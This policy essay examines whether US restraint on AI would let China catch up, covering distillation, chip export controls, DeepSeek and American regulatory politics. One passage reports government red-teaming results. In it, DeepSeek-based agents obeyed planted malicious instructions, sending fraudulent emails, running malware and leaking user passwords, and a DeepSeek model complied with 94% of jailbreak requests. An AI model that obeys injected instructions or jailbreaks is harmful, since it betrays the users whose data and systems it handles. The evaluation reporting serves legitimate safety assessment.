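Published research would shrink slowly, if at all. The leading American companies already withhold their most important methods, so a halt to their training runs would remove few papers. Chinese labs would keep publishing, and so would universities unless the restraint covered them too. Open weights and tools would hardly be affected, because Chinese developers would keep the copies they have, and by 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

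Distillation depends more on access to American models than on their progress. Under a moratorium on training, American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models, and Chinese labs could keep copying them. The gains would shrink as the copies approached the originals, which would no longer be improving. If the companies or the government managed to block the copying, distillation could end within weeks, but they could do that without slowing American AI development. Advocates of racing and of restraint can both want the copying blocked, though restraint advocates have the additional reason that China would then be less able to catch up during a pause.

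Reinforcement learning on checkable problems would continue during an American pause. R1-Zero improved by trial and error, without a better model to imitate, and the method does not require an American lab to be ahead. It works best in mathematics, programming and parts of computer security, where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. In those fields a Chinese lab could probably keep advancing, though with more mistakes. Progress would be more likely to slow in writing, judgement and other skills that are hard to score, because a lab needs examples from people or from a better model to teach them.

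Premise 3 is therefore partly true. China's progress would start to slow some months into a long American pause, but R1 is good evidence that it would not stop. To get reasoning out of a pretrained model, according to DeepSeek, a lab needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute. Chinese labs can produce the first two themselves, but they still relied heavily on American chip designs for compute.

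## Whether chip controls kept China behind

A lab with no American example left to follow can still try its own ideas, but every trial takes compute. If export controls keep Chinese labs short of chips, the shortage limits how fast they can advance, whether American labs are racing or standing still. China would then keep up its pace through an American slowdown, as premise 3 says, but that pace would be slow and China could not raise it at will. The US would therefore lose less of its lead by being cautious. It could also keep or tighten the controls while it slowed its own developers.

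A shortage of chips would slow Chinese labs without stopping them, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. At the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found, a Chinese lab with a tenth of the compute used for an American model would need 27 months to match it with no new chips, or 16 months if the lab doubled its stock every year. In this example, a complete block on new chips would delay the lab by 11 months, or more if the shortage also slowed the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

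### What China could buy, and when

Most of the following dates come from RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) and a client alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | US rule or decision | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | Barred the A100 and H100, but not the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply |
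| October 2023 | Revised controls | Barred the H800, but not the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Memory rule | Barred high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to run models quickly |
| January 2025 | Foundry rule | Tightened checks on AI chips that contract manufacturers make for others |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Set up worldwide licensing, which the next administration declined to enforce |
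| Around the start of 2026 | H200 decision | Let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese customers |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |

DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and it trained V3 on H800s, which were legal for a year. According to RAND, the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month of the October 2022 rule but took until October 2023 to correct it. If it had acted at once, DeepSeek would have had to use chips like the H20, which has about 1/6.7 of the H100's computational performance. By that ratio alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match its 2,048 H800s.

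### Two readings of January 2025

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published two days after the stock market crash, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. It said American engineers had so much compute that they felt little pressure to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to. Once China could also make leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary recommended that the US stay ahead through investment and light regulation, and stop trying to hinder its rivals.

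The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) appeared the next day and drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that the controls had taken full effect only in October 2023, and that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users. Nvidia had just begun to ship the successor to the H100. The paper predicted that the controls would matter more each year as American labs moved to newer chips and China's stockpile aged. RAND and Amodei also thought it too early to call the controls a failure. Amodei added that DeepSeek had not been much more constrained by chip supply than American companies, so the controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

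RAND offered another argument against the claim that scarcity breeds efficiency. If it did, we would expect start-ups with little compute to lead the field. The Foundation for American Innovation said that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would be better off without 90% of their chips, but it conceded that the controls had forced DeepSeek to look for tricks.

Both sides can find support in V3's engineering. Without the controls, DeepSeek would not have had to write special code for the H800's slow links. But most of V3's savings came from its mixture-of-experts design, and slow links were a reason to avoid that design. A general shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek toward it anyway, but labs with plenty of chips also want to reduce computation.

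In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a Carnegie Endowment interview, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) said DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the chip controls. They thought DeepSeek had cast doubt on the hope that controls could stop China from training any highly capable model, but had not refuted the more modest hope that controls could slow China in building an AI industry and spreading powerful systems through its economy and military, which takes far more chips than one training run.

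The timing favors the defenders of the controls. DeepSeek succeeded with chips it could lawfully buy, which is little evidence of what it could have done without them. But if the controls had barely begun to constrain China by the end of 2024, as their defenders argue, they can't explain much of China's lag up to then.

The same reading implies that the gap should have grown afterward. Amodei expected the difference in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres, and Winter-Levy thought the gap between the countries could reopen. Yet in broad measurements for 2026, the lag was four to eight months, close to the seven-month average for 2023 to 2025. Either Chinese labs got restricted chips despite the controls, or they found ways to compensate, or chips matter less than the controls' defenders thought.

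### Amodei's two worlds

Amodei's case for the controls was mainly a forecast about 2026 and 2027. It has five steps:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China's own chips will not be competitive any time soon, so China would have to get millions of American-designed ones.
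4. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade, but ten billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may also be physically hard to move.
5. Only well-enforced controls can therefore keep China from having such AI.

If China gets the chips, both it and the US will have AI that brings extremely rapid advances in science and technology. Amodei called this a bipolar world and feared that China would then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take the lead in everything. If China doesn't get the chips, only the US and its allies will have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, even a temporary lead might become lasting.

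In February 2025 ChinaTalk asked Amodei how his support for chip controls fitted with his warnings about racing. He replied that the two did not conflict, and that he worried about a race in which the US and China are equally matched. On this view controls can support caution, because a country with a secure lead can slow down and still stay ahead.

It is too early to judge the whole forecast, because its window runs to the end of 2027. Amodei has since moved it back slightly. In a January 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years, which means by early 2028 at the latest.

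The steps about chips have held up fairly well so far. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in mid-2026, a fiftieth of one million. That figure is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 in early 2025. But Chinese developers were only months behind the public frontier in 2026, while by Amodei's reasoning the chip shortage should have been opening a much wider gap in capability. He could still be right if the next large advance takes millions of chips.

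The US also did not follow the policy Amodei proposed. Around the start of 2026, President Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Because the US had partly relaxed its controls, China's lag in 2026 can't show what Amodei's stricter version would have achieved.

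### What DeepSeek's founder said

Before R1 made him famous, Liang Wenfeng said in an interview that the Foundation for American Innovation quoted that money had "never been the problem" for DeepSeek, but the bans on advanced chips were. Although he had an interest in buying more chips, his statement is useful evidence that the controls had an effect.

Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to meeting minutes leaked in July 2026, Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute. Another account of the meeting put the lag at six to 18 months. Liang also said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the most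 advanced Chinese ones use tens of billions.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the leaked minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. That suggests the minutes are at least close to what he said, but individual figures could be wrong.

The minutes suggest that money, as well as chips, had become a problem for DeepSeek. Liang also said that the company could not afford to train a model on the American scale even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute.

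According to Momentum Works' translation of an unconfirmed recording, Liang said in the question-and-answer session that another bottleneck was Chinese labs' lack of high-quality labelled data, the examples people prepare to teach a model difficult skills. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, that Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only half a year, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were now labelling data. The limit on this work "isn't set by money or cards" (chips), he said, and he expected Chinese labs to handle the problem fairly well within a year. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, would be an obvious shortcut.

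The lag is also shorter than the twentyfold difference in compute would predict. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold to fourfold a year, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute should need 26 to 35 months to reach the leader's present level. Liang estimates the lag at 12 to 18 months, and outside measurements put it lower. Better methods or distillation could explain the shorter lag.

### Huawei, smugglers and landlords

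China has three ways around the controls: it can make its own chips, smuggle American ones, or rent American ones abroad.

In early 2025 Huawei's chips were poor substitutes. RAND called them uncompetitive and noted that the Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. Reports in October 2024 revealed that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, had violated the controls by making at least hundreds of thousands of the circuits for Huawei's AI chips.

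According to the minutes, Liang thought by July 2026 that Huawei's newest large system was comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. The main constraint was how many Huawei could make. DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's chips using its own programming language, with a reported performance loss of 1 to 2%. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei had set aside 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips for DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang was only cautiously optimistic about using Huawei's chips for training, and investors asked about that more than anything else.

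If Liang is right, how fast China can advance depends less and less on whether Nvidia may sell there, and more on whether Huawei can get the memory and manufacturing equipment to expand. RAND thought the US had already been slow to restrict memory. News of the planned ban came out in July 2024, five months before the ban took effect, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. An American pause of several years would also give Huawei several years to build up production.

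As for smuggling, Liang reportedly told investors that other companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He presumably meant chips that the US bars from China. The minutes, as reported, don't include the number of chips.

Renting chips was simpler than smuggling them. The controls applied to shipping a chip, so a Chinese company could use banned chips in Malaysia without importing any. Both camps had pointed this out in January 2025. Brookings counted it among the reasons the controls were weak, and the Foundation for American Innovation wanted Congress to close the gap. Renting also weakens step 4 of Amodei's forecast, because a company that rents chips doesn't need to smuggle them.

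Remote access to chips abroad and chip smuggling can overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

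### The rule of 19 November 2026

The US then issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls.

Under the rule, anyone who ships advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. That is at most about 1,000 H800s, less than half of the cluster that trained V3. Linked data centres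 count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent.

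The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models if it loses all its overseas computing power. The company, which released Kimi K3 in July, usually releases a major model every six months.

Longer gaps between releases would increase the lag considerably, because an unchanged model falls another month behind every month if the frontier keeps moving at the same rate. If a Moonshot model is five months behind at release, it will be 11 months behind by the time a successor appears six months later, or 17 months behind if the successor takes a year. Other Chinese companies may release better models in the meantime, so the national lag would grow by less.

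Z.ai is also in trouble, but only partly because of chips. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources said American companies' safeguards against distillation had helped delay it, and the chip rule could now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size, and said a new design let it match models of two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the company found a partial way around its chip shortage within days of the new rule.

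### One lag, two possible causes

Since 2025 the US has limited China's supply of chips while American labs have improved their models very quickly. Either could keep China four to eight months behind, so the lag alone can't show which one does. If the controls cause the lag, the US could slow its developers, keep the controls and lose its lead only gradually. If the speed of American labs causes it, Chinese labs would catch up within months of a slowdown, or somewhat later if having fewer new American models to learn from slowed them too.

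The two causes can be separated only if one changes while the other stays the same. American labs have not slowed down. The November rule changed the supply of chips, but it came just as OpenAI and Anthropic were getting better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both. If their releases slow down in 2027, race advocates could blame the loss of chips, while restraint advocates could blame the loss of American models to copy.

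Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be more informative. They all face the crackdown on distillation, but some rely on rented chips much more than others. If Moonshot slows down in 2027 and companies with more chips of their own do not, the chip shortage is the likely reason.

For now, the evidence suggests that chips are one cause among several. Liang's complaints and Moonshot's expectations are hard to explain if the controls do nothing. But if chips were all that mattered, a twentyfold shortage of compute should have put DeepSeek much further behind than it is. Within China, the companies with the most chips have not clearly led. Huawei sold more chips to the big internet companies than to DeepSeek, yet start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai made the Chinese models that came closest to the frontier in the 2026 tests. The big companies may be using their chips to serve customers.

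A restraint advocate who relies on the chip controls also has to assume that the US would keep them during a slowdown. A moratorium on training would reduce American demand for chips, which would give Nvidia more reason to press for sales to China. The US government approved H200 sales to China even without a moratorium.

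## How race advocates used the episode

The administration that later approved the H200 sales began citing DeepSeek within a week of R1's release, mainly as a reason for fewer rules at home. Other race advocates concluded that the US should sell China fewer chips. Tighter chip controls should lengthen the American lead, which would let American labs be cautious with less risk of losing it. Cutting rules would help only if the rules were slowing those labs.

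### The first week

On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's shares crashed, Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Sputnik, launched by the Soviet Union in October 1957, was the first artificial satellite. Five days after the post, Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's firm, explained the comparison in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. Rampell wrote that the satellite did little but beep, yet the fear of falling behind pushed the US government into an expensive crash programme, and by 1969 Americans had landed on the moon.

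The Sputnik comparison fits the alarm over R1 better than it fits the technology. The Soviet Union was the first to put a satellite into orbit, whereas OpenAI had previewed a model like R1 four months before R1's release. Rampell says Sputnik also led to heavy government spending. Andreessen favored a different remedy in his 2023 essay, where he mostly wanted the government to leave AI companies alone.

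President Trump spoke about DeepSeek on 27 January, in a speech to House Republicans. Most reports quoted his phrase "a wake-up call for our industries", but the official transcript on govinfo shows that he was at least as pleased as worried. He said that a Chinese company had apparently found a faster and much cheaper way to make AI, but that nobody really knew if this was true. He called it "a positive", because American companies would do the same and spend less. When a reporter later asked him whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

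In the same speech, Trump promised tariffs of up to 100% on imported chips to make manufacturers build factories in the US. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, said this was "in clear tension" with the drive to build AI, since American data centres run on chips from Taiwan (quoted in Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Tariffs that high could have burdened American labs far more than the rules Trump had just revoked.

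David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, cited R1 in arguing against President Biden's executive order on AI. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. He said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "(Obviously not.)" Sacks was asserting premise 1, that rules slow American developers materially, and premise 4, that China would not restrain itself. The next day he also addressed premise 2, estimating the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

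### Fewer rules or fewer chips

Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, wanted the US to "race faster" and to tighten export controls on chips. He wrote that DeepSeek was a wake-up call, but "it doesn't change the strategy". His strategy predated the panic. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he had bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that America must win the AI war. Amodei also concluded that the US should enforce its chip controls better.

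Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. He also doubted that Trump's good mood would spread to national security officials, who had yet to react to a Chinese AI product popular around the world.

Sacks took the opposite view on chips. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. For him, winning the race meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he counted chip sales to China as a gain.

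The administration used the short lead as an argument against safety rules and market share as an argument for chip sales, and the two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the priority is protecting a lead of only three to six months, selling China better chips is hard to justify. The sales are easier to defend if market share matters most, but then a safety rule for new frontier models is much less of a threat, because it would not stop Nvidia from selling chips or American companies from selling the models they already have. A race advocate who cared above all about staying ahead would have wanted both light rules and tight export controls, as Wang did.

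### From a post to a policy

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit* reported.

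Vance credited America's lead to "an open regulatory environment", in a passage that VOA quoted. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim two weeks earlier that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies. The order had been in force for almost fifteen months before the new administration took office. If the regulatory environment was open during that time, the order can't have held companies back much. Vance may have been thinking of a longer period, but he and Sacks defended the same policy with opposite accounts of the recent past.

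On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House a much longer list of requests, signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025). Lehane wrote that R1 was at best "on par with several US models", but that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also called DeepSeek state-subsidized and state-controlled, although the company's known funding came from Liang's hedge fund.

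OpenAI's main requests were:

- a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, such as California's defeated SB 1047, in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers;
- continued chip controls on China, with fewer limits on sales to friendly countries;
- legal protection for training on copyrighted material;
- public money, faster permits and new transmission lines for data centres;
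- faster approval for federal agencies to buy AI.

The first request differs sharply from Altman's 2023 testimony, where he suggested that the government might license and test powerful models. Under the request, companies would take part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". On copyright, Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, and that if American companies lacked the same freedom, "the race for AI is effectively over".

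DeepSeek is poor evidence for most of this. When it caught up with o1, no state law on frontier safety was in force and no American court had stopped OpenAI from training on copyrighted text. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI and Meta were both citing DeepSeek in support of policies they had lobbied for before the company was well known. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. The companies may be right about these policies even if their reasons are selfish, but their requests don't depend on anything learned in January 2025.

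The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". It opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race, in a passage quoted by Asia Times. Ford (2025) writes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan presents dominance as a foundation of national security. The plan lists over 90 federal actions, including removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up construction and buying more AI for the military. It also directs CAISI to test Chinese models, which led the government to publish its measurements of how far they lag.

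That December, Trump signed an order to weaken state AI laws, on the grounds that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). By then, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched a political fund called Leading the Future. According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

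### The argument at its strongest

Slogans like these are easy to mock, but there is a serious argument behind them:

1. The United States leads by only a few months.
2. Rules that each look harmless can add up to a delay of a few months.
3. A country that loses the lead may never get it back.
4. The United States should therefore avoid even small delays, unless they bring very large benefits.

The measurements support the first step of the argument. Sacks's estimate of a three-to-six-month lead was fair in January 2025, and even the four to eight months measured in 2026 is short compared with the time legislation usually takes.

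The third step is the weakest, and R1 is evidence against it. If a company with fewer and worse chips could match o1 within months of its release, American companies, with several times as much compute, should be able to close a gap of the same size. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations made a related point in Froman's collection of reactions, arguing that DeepSeek's ability to build on existing models shows that first-mover advantages may be limited for this generation of AI.

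To defend the third step, a race advocate has to explain why catching up would become much harder. Amodei suggests one reason, which is that AI that helps build better AI could make a temporary lead permanent. This could be true, but rapidly self-improving AI is also what many restraint advocates most want to approach slowly. A race advocate who uses this argument has to accept premise 5 in the form that is hardest to defend, that Chinese control of such a system would be worse than the risk of building it in a hurry.

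The other reason is commercial. The government's summary of the *AI Action Plan* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. Chinese models have spread, and CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January. But a company can change its AI model much more easily than a country can replace its telephone network, and customers mostly chose DeepSeek because it was cheap and they could run it themselves. American developers could respond by cutting prices or releasing open-weight models of their own, whatever the safety rules for frontier models.

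### What Biden's order did to American labs

The second step holds only if rules add up to months of delay, and that depends on the rules. Sacks named a specific rule, so his claim can be checked.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, such as studying the effects of AI on cybersecurity, education and jobs. It mainly required frontier developers to tell the government when they trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

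V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The threshold was therefore about 30 times as high:

10^26 / (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 30.

The order also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^15 each, or 3 × 10^18 together, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. An American start-up could have built V3 in the same way without filing a report under either rule, so the order did not hinder the kind of cheap, efficient work that had caused the alarm.

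The order did not visibly hold back the largest companies either. It was in force when OpenAI previewed o1, the model DeepSeek was following, in September 2024, and when OpenAI announced o3 that December. OpenAI might have moved faster without the order, but nobody has estimated the delay, and reporting on a training run is a small job for a company of that size.

If the order had been holding American companies back, their lead should have grown after Trump revoked it, other things being equal. But their lead in 2026 was no greater than it had been on average before. Chinese labs may have gained from distillation and looser chip controls, so this comparison can't prove that the order was harmless. Still, neither the period under the order nor the period after it supports Sacks's claim.

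### The rules still to come

The best reply is that the danger lay in the stricter rules the order could have led to, rather than in the order itself. Even without any change, a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. If the compute in a typical run rises fourfold a year, a developer that starts at V3's level will cross 10^26 operations after about two and a half years. And once companies are reporting their training runs to an agency, it is easy to give that agency the power to stop one.

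State laws were the more immediate worry. In its submission, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states by March 2025. In January 2026, Sacks said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" the US could lose the race. These totals exaggerate the threat to frontier labs, because they include any bill about AI and state legislatures pass only a fraction of bills. But a developer cannot know which bills will pass, and may have to plan for several.

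OpenAI's submission also gives an example of a slow approval process, though Lehane raised it for another purpose. Companies that want to sell cloud software to the federal government must get a security accreditation that takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. If licensing a training run took as long as the federal accreditation, the delay would exceed the American lead on any of the broad measurements for 2026, and Premise 1 would be true.

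The claim that restraint would hand China the lead is much harder to defend for the rules that Washington considered next. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order on the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, but he cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a slimmer version, which set up a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in the earlier draft (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*).

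Shortening the period seemed reasonable because 90 days is the entire American lead by Sacks's lower estimate, but delaying a release need not delay training. The longer period would give Chinese competitors 60 more days to release something comparable, while American labs would lose little or no progress, and any lab that objected could decline to take part.

Race advocates did not all agree on this either. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Fortune (2026) that Sacks and the Silicon Valley wing of Trump's supporters had prevailed for now. But he thought opinion was hardening against them on the right as well as the left, and that Mythos would be only the first of several models to pose a serious security threat.

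### What China asks of its own companies

Sacks's "(Obviously not.)" was factually wrong, as Meyer pointed out the day after the post. China already had extensive AI rules, and DeepSeek built V3 and R1 under them.

China's most important AI rules are the generative AI measures of 2023. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that a company must register its model with the government and test it before offering it to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give answers the government considers correct to at least 90% of them. The company must also screen its training data. The main purpose is to keep chatbots within China's censorship rules. Over the past two years the government has added measures on labelling AI-generated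 content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

At first these rules slowed companies down. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on chatbots and turned to industrial uses of AI. Sheehan recalls that in mid-2023, when the measures took effect, China's best models were well behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. Instead, he says, they "largely" caught up. That is too generous given the measured lag, but the gap clearly narrowed between 2023 and early 2025.

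He gives two explanations. The first is that policy matters less than people in politics tend to think, and talent, capital and compute matter more. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country. The second is the way China regulates, which officials describe as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". China has issued a series of narrow rules, each building on the last, rather than a single AI law like the European Union's. It has often left the details to technical standards that companies help write. Regulators who had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with developers, and enforcement became quicker and more sensible.

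Sheehan's account does not rule out that regulation slowed Chinese labs. We don't know how fast they would have advanced without the rules, and a wait of several months is as long as China's entire lag behind the United States in a good year. Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China to catch up. He also thinks America's greater capital and compute have helped it regain some of its advantage since 2025, which fits his view that rules are a secondary factor in both countries. Liang's reported remarks to investors in 2026, in which he blamed chips and training data rather than censorship, also fit that view.

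The Chinese rules apply when a company wants to offer a model to the public, so a lab can keep training while it waits to release one. This makes them a fair comparison for an American law on testing before release, which would probably require much less of companies, but not for a cap on training.

### Weak safeguards and voluntary promises

A race advocate can accept everything Sheehan says about Chinese rules and still believe premise 4. Most of those rules restrict political content in model outputs. American proposals mostly concern models that help people commit crimes, attack computer systems or build weapons, and DeepSeek has a poor record in these areas.

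One part of CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested whether models working as agents on ordinary tasks would obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. Agents based on the May 2025 version of R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than frontier American models to obey these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on their users' passwords.

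In the second test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get past a model's training to refuse. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, even though CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. The ratio of 12 doesn't show how often either group of models failed. So a model from a heavily regulated country, built by a company used to political tests, can still do almost anything a criminal asks. Weak safeguards also matter more in an open-weight model, because the developer can't correct them in copies that people have already downloaded.

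This supports premise 4 and gives race advocates an argument for premise 5, since a world that relied on Chinese models would currently rely on less secure ones. It doesn't support premise 1, because the American models in the evaluation were both harder to misuse and more capable. Their developers had spent time and money on safeguards, mostly without any law requiring it, and had stayed ahead.

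DeepSeek had in fact promised to do better. In December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by a think tank under China's industry ministry. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the signatories undertook to:

- have testers attack their models to find severe threats (known as red-teaming);
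- be open about what their models can and can't do;
- set up teams responsible for safety;
- protect data and critical infrastructure;
- take suitable safety measures for open-source projects.

Much of the language in the Chinese commitments resembles that of the commitments OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines, levels of dangerous capability that would oblige them to act, and to say in advance what they would do if a model reached one. The Chinese commitments contain no red lines. Singer suggests the Chinese government didn't want to appear to over-regulate AI while it was counting on the technology to help the economy.

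Promises of this kind are easy to make, and the version of R1 that complied with 94% of malicious requests came out five months after DeepSeek signed. But the industry alliance behind the commitments had made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The later measures that Sheehan lists deal with labels, users' mental health and jobs, not dangerous capabilities, though in January 2025 it was reasonable to expect that the safety commitments would also lead to rules.

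None of this shows what China would do if the US restrained itself first or offered an agreement. American talk of an AI race probably doesn't encourage restraint there. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who is critical of the race framing, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. To the extent that this is true, premise 4 becomes more accurate the more often American officials act on it.

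### After Kimi K3

The argument returned when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was gone and that the administration faced "an existential question" about how to stay competitive while calls for regulation were growing. It warned that tougher safety rules "could slow U.S. labs just as China accelerates", but added that looser oversight would raise the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities. It also reported that K3 may have benefited from smuggled chips and distillation from American models, neither of which is related to safety rules.

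Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, found people in Washington discussing three questions a few days later: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. None of these questions was about how fast American labs should go. Even though the lead had apparently shrunk to weeks, it wasn't obvious that removing safety rules would do much to restore it.

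There was also little to remove, since the federal programme for testing new models was voluntary and six weeks old. If legal uncertainty was making OpenAI and Anthropic hold back stronger models, as scaling01 suspected, that hurt their customers and helped Moonshot's publicity, but it did not mean that China had caught up.

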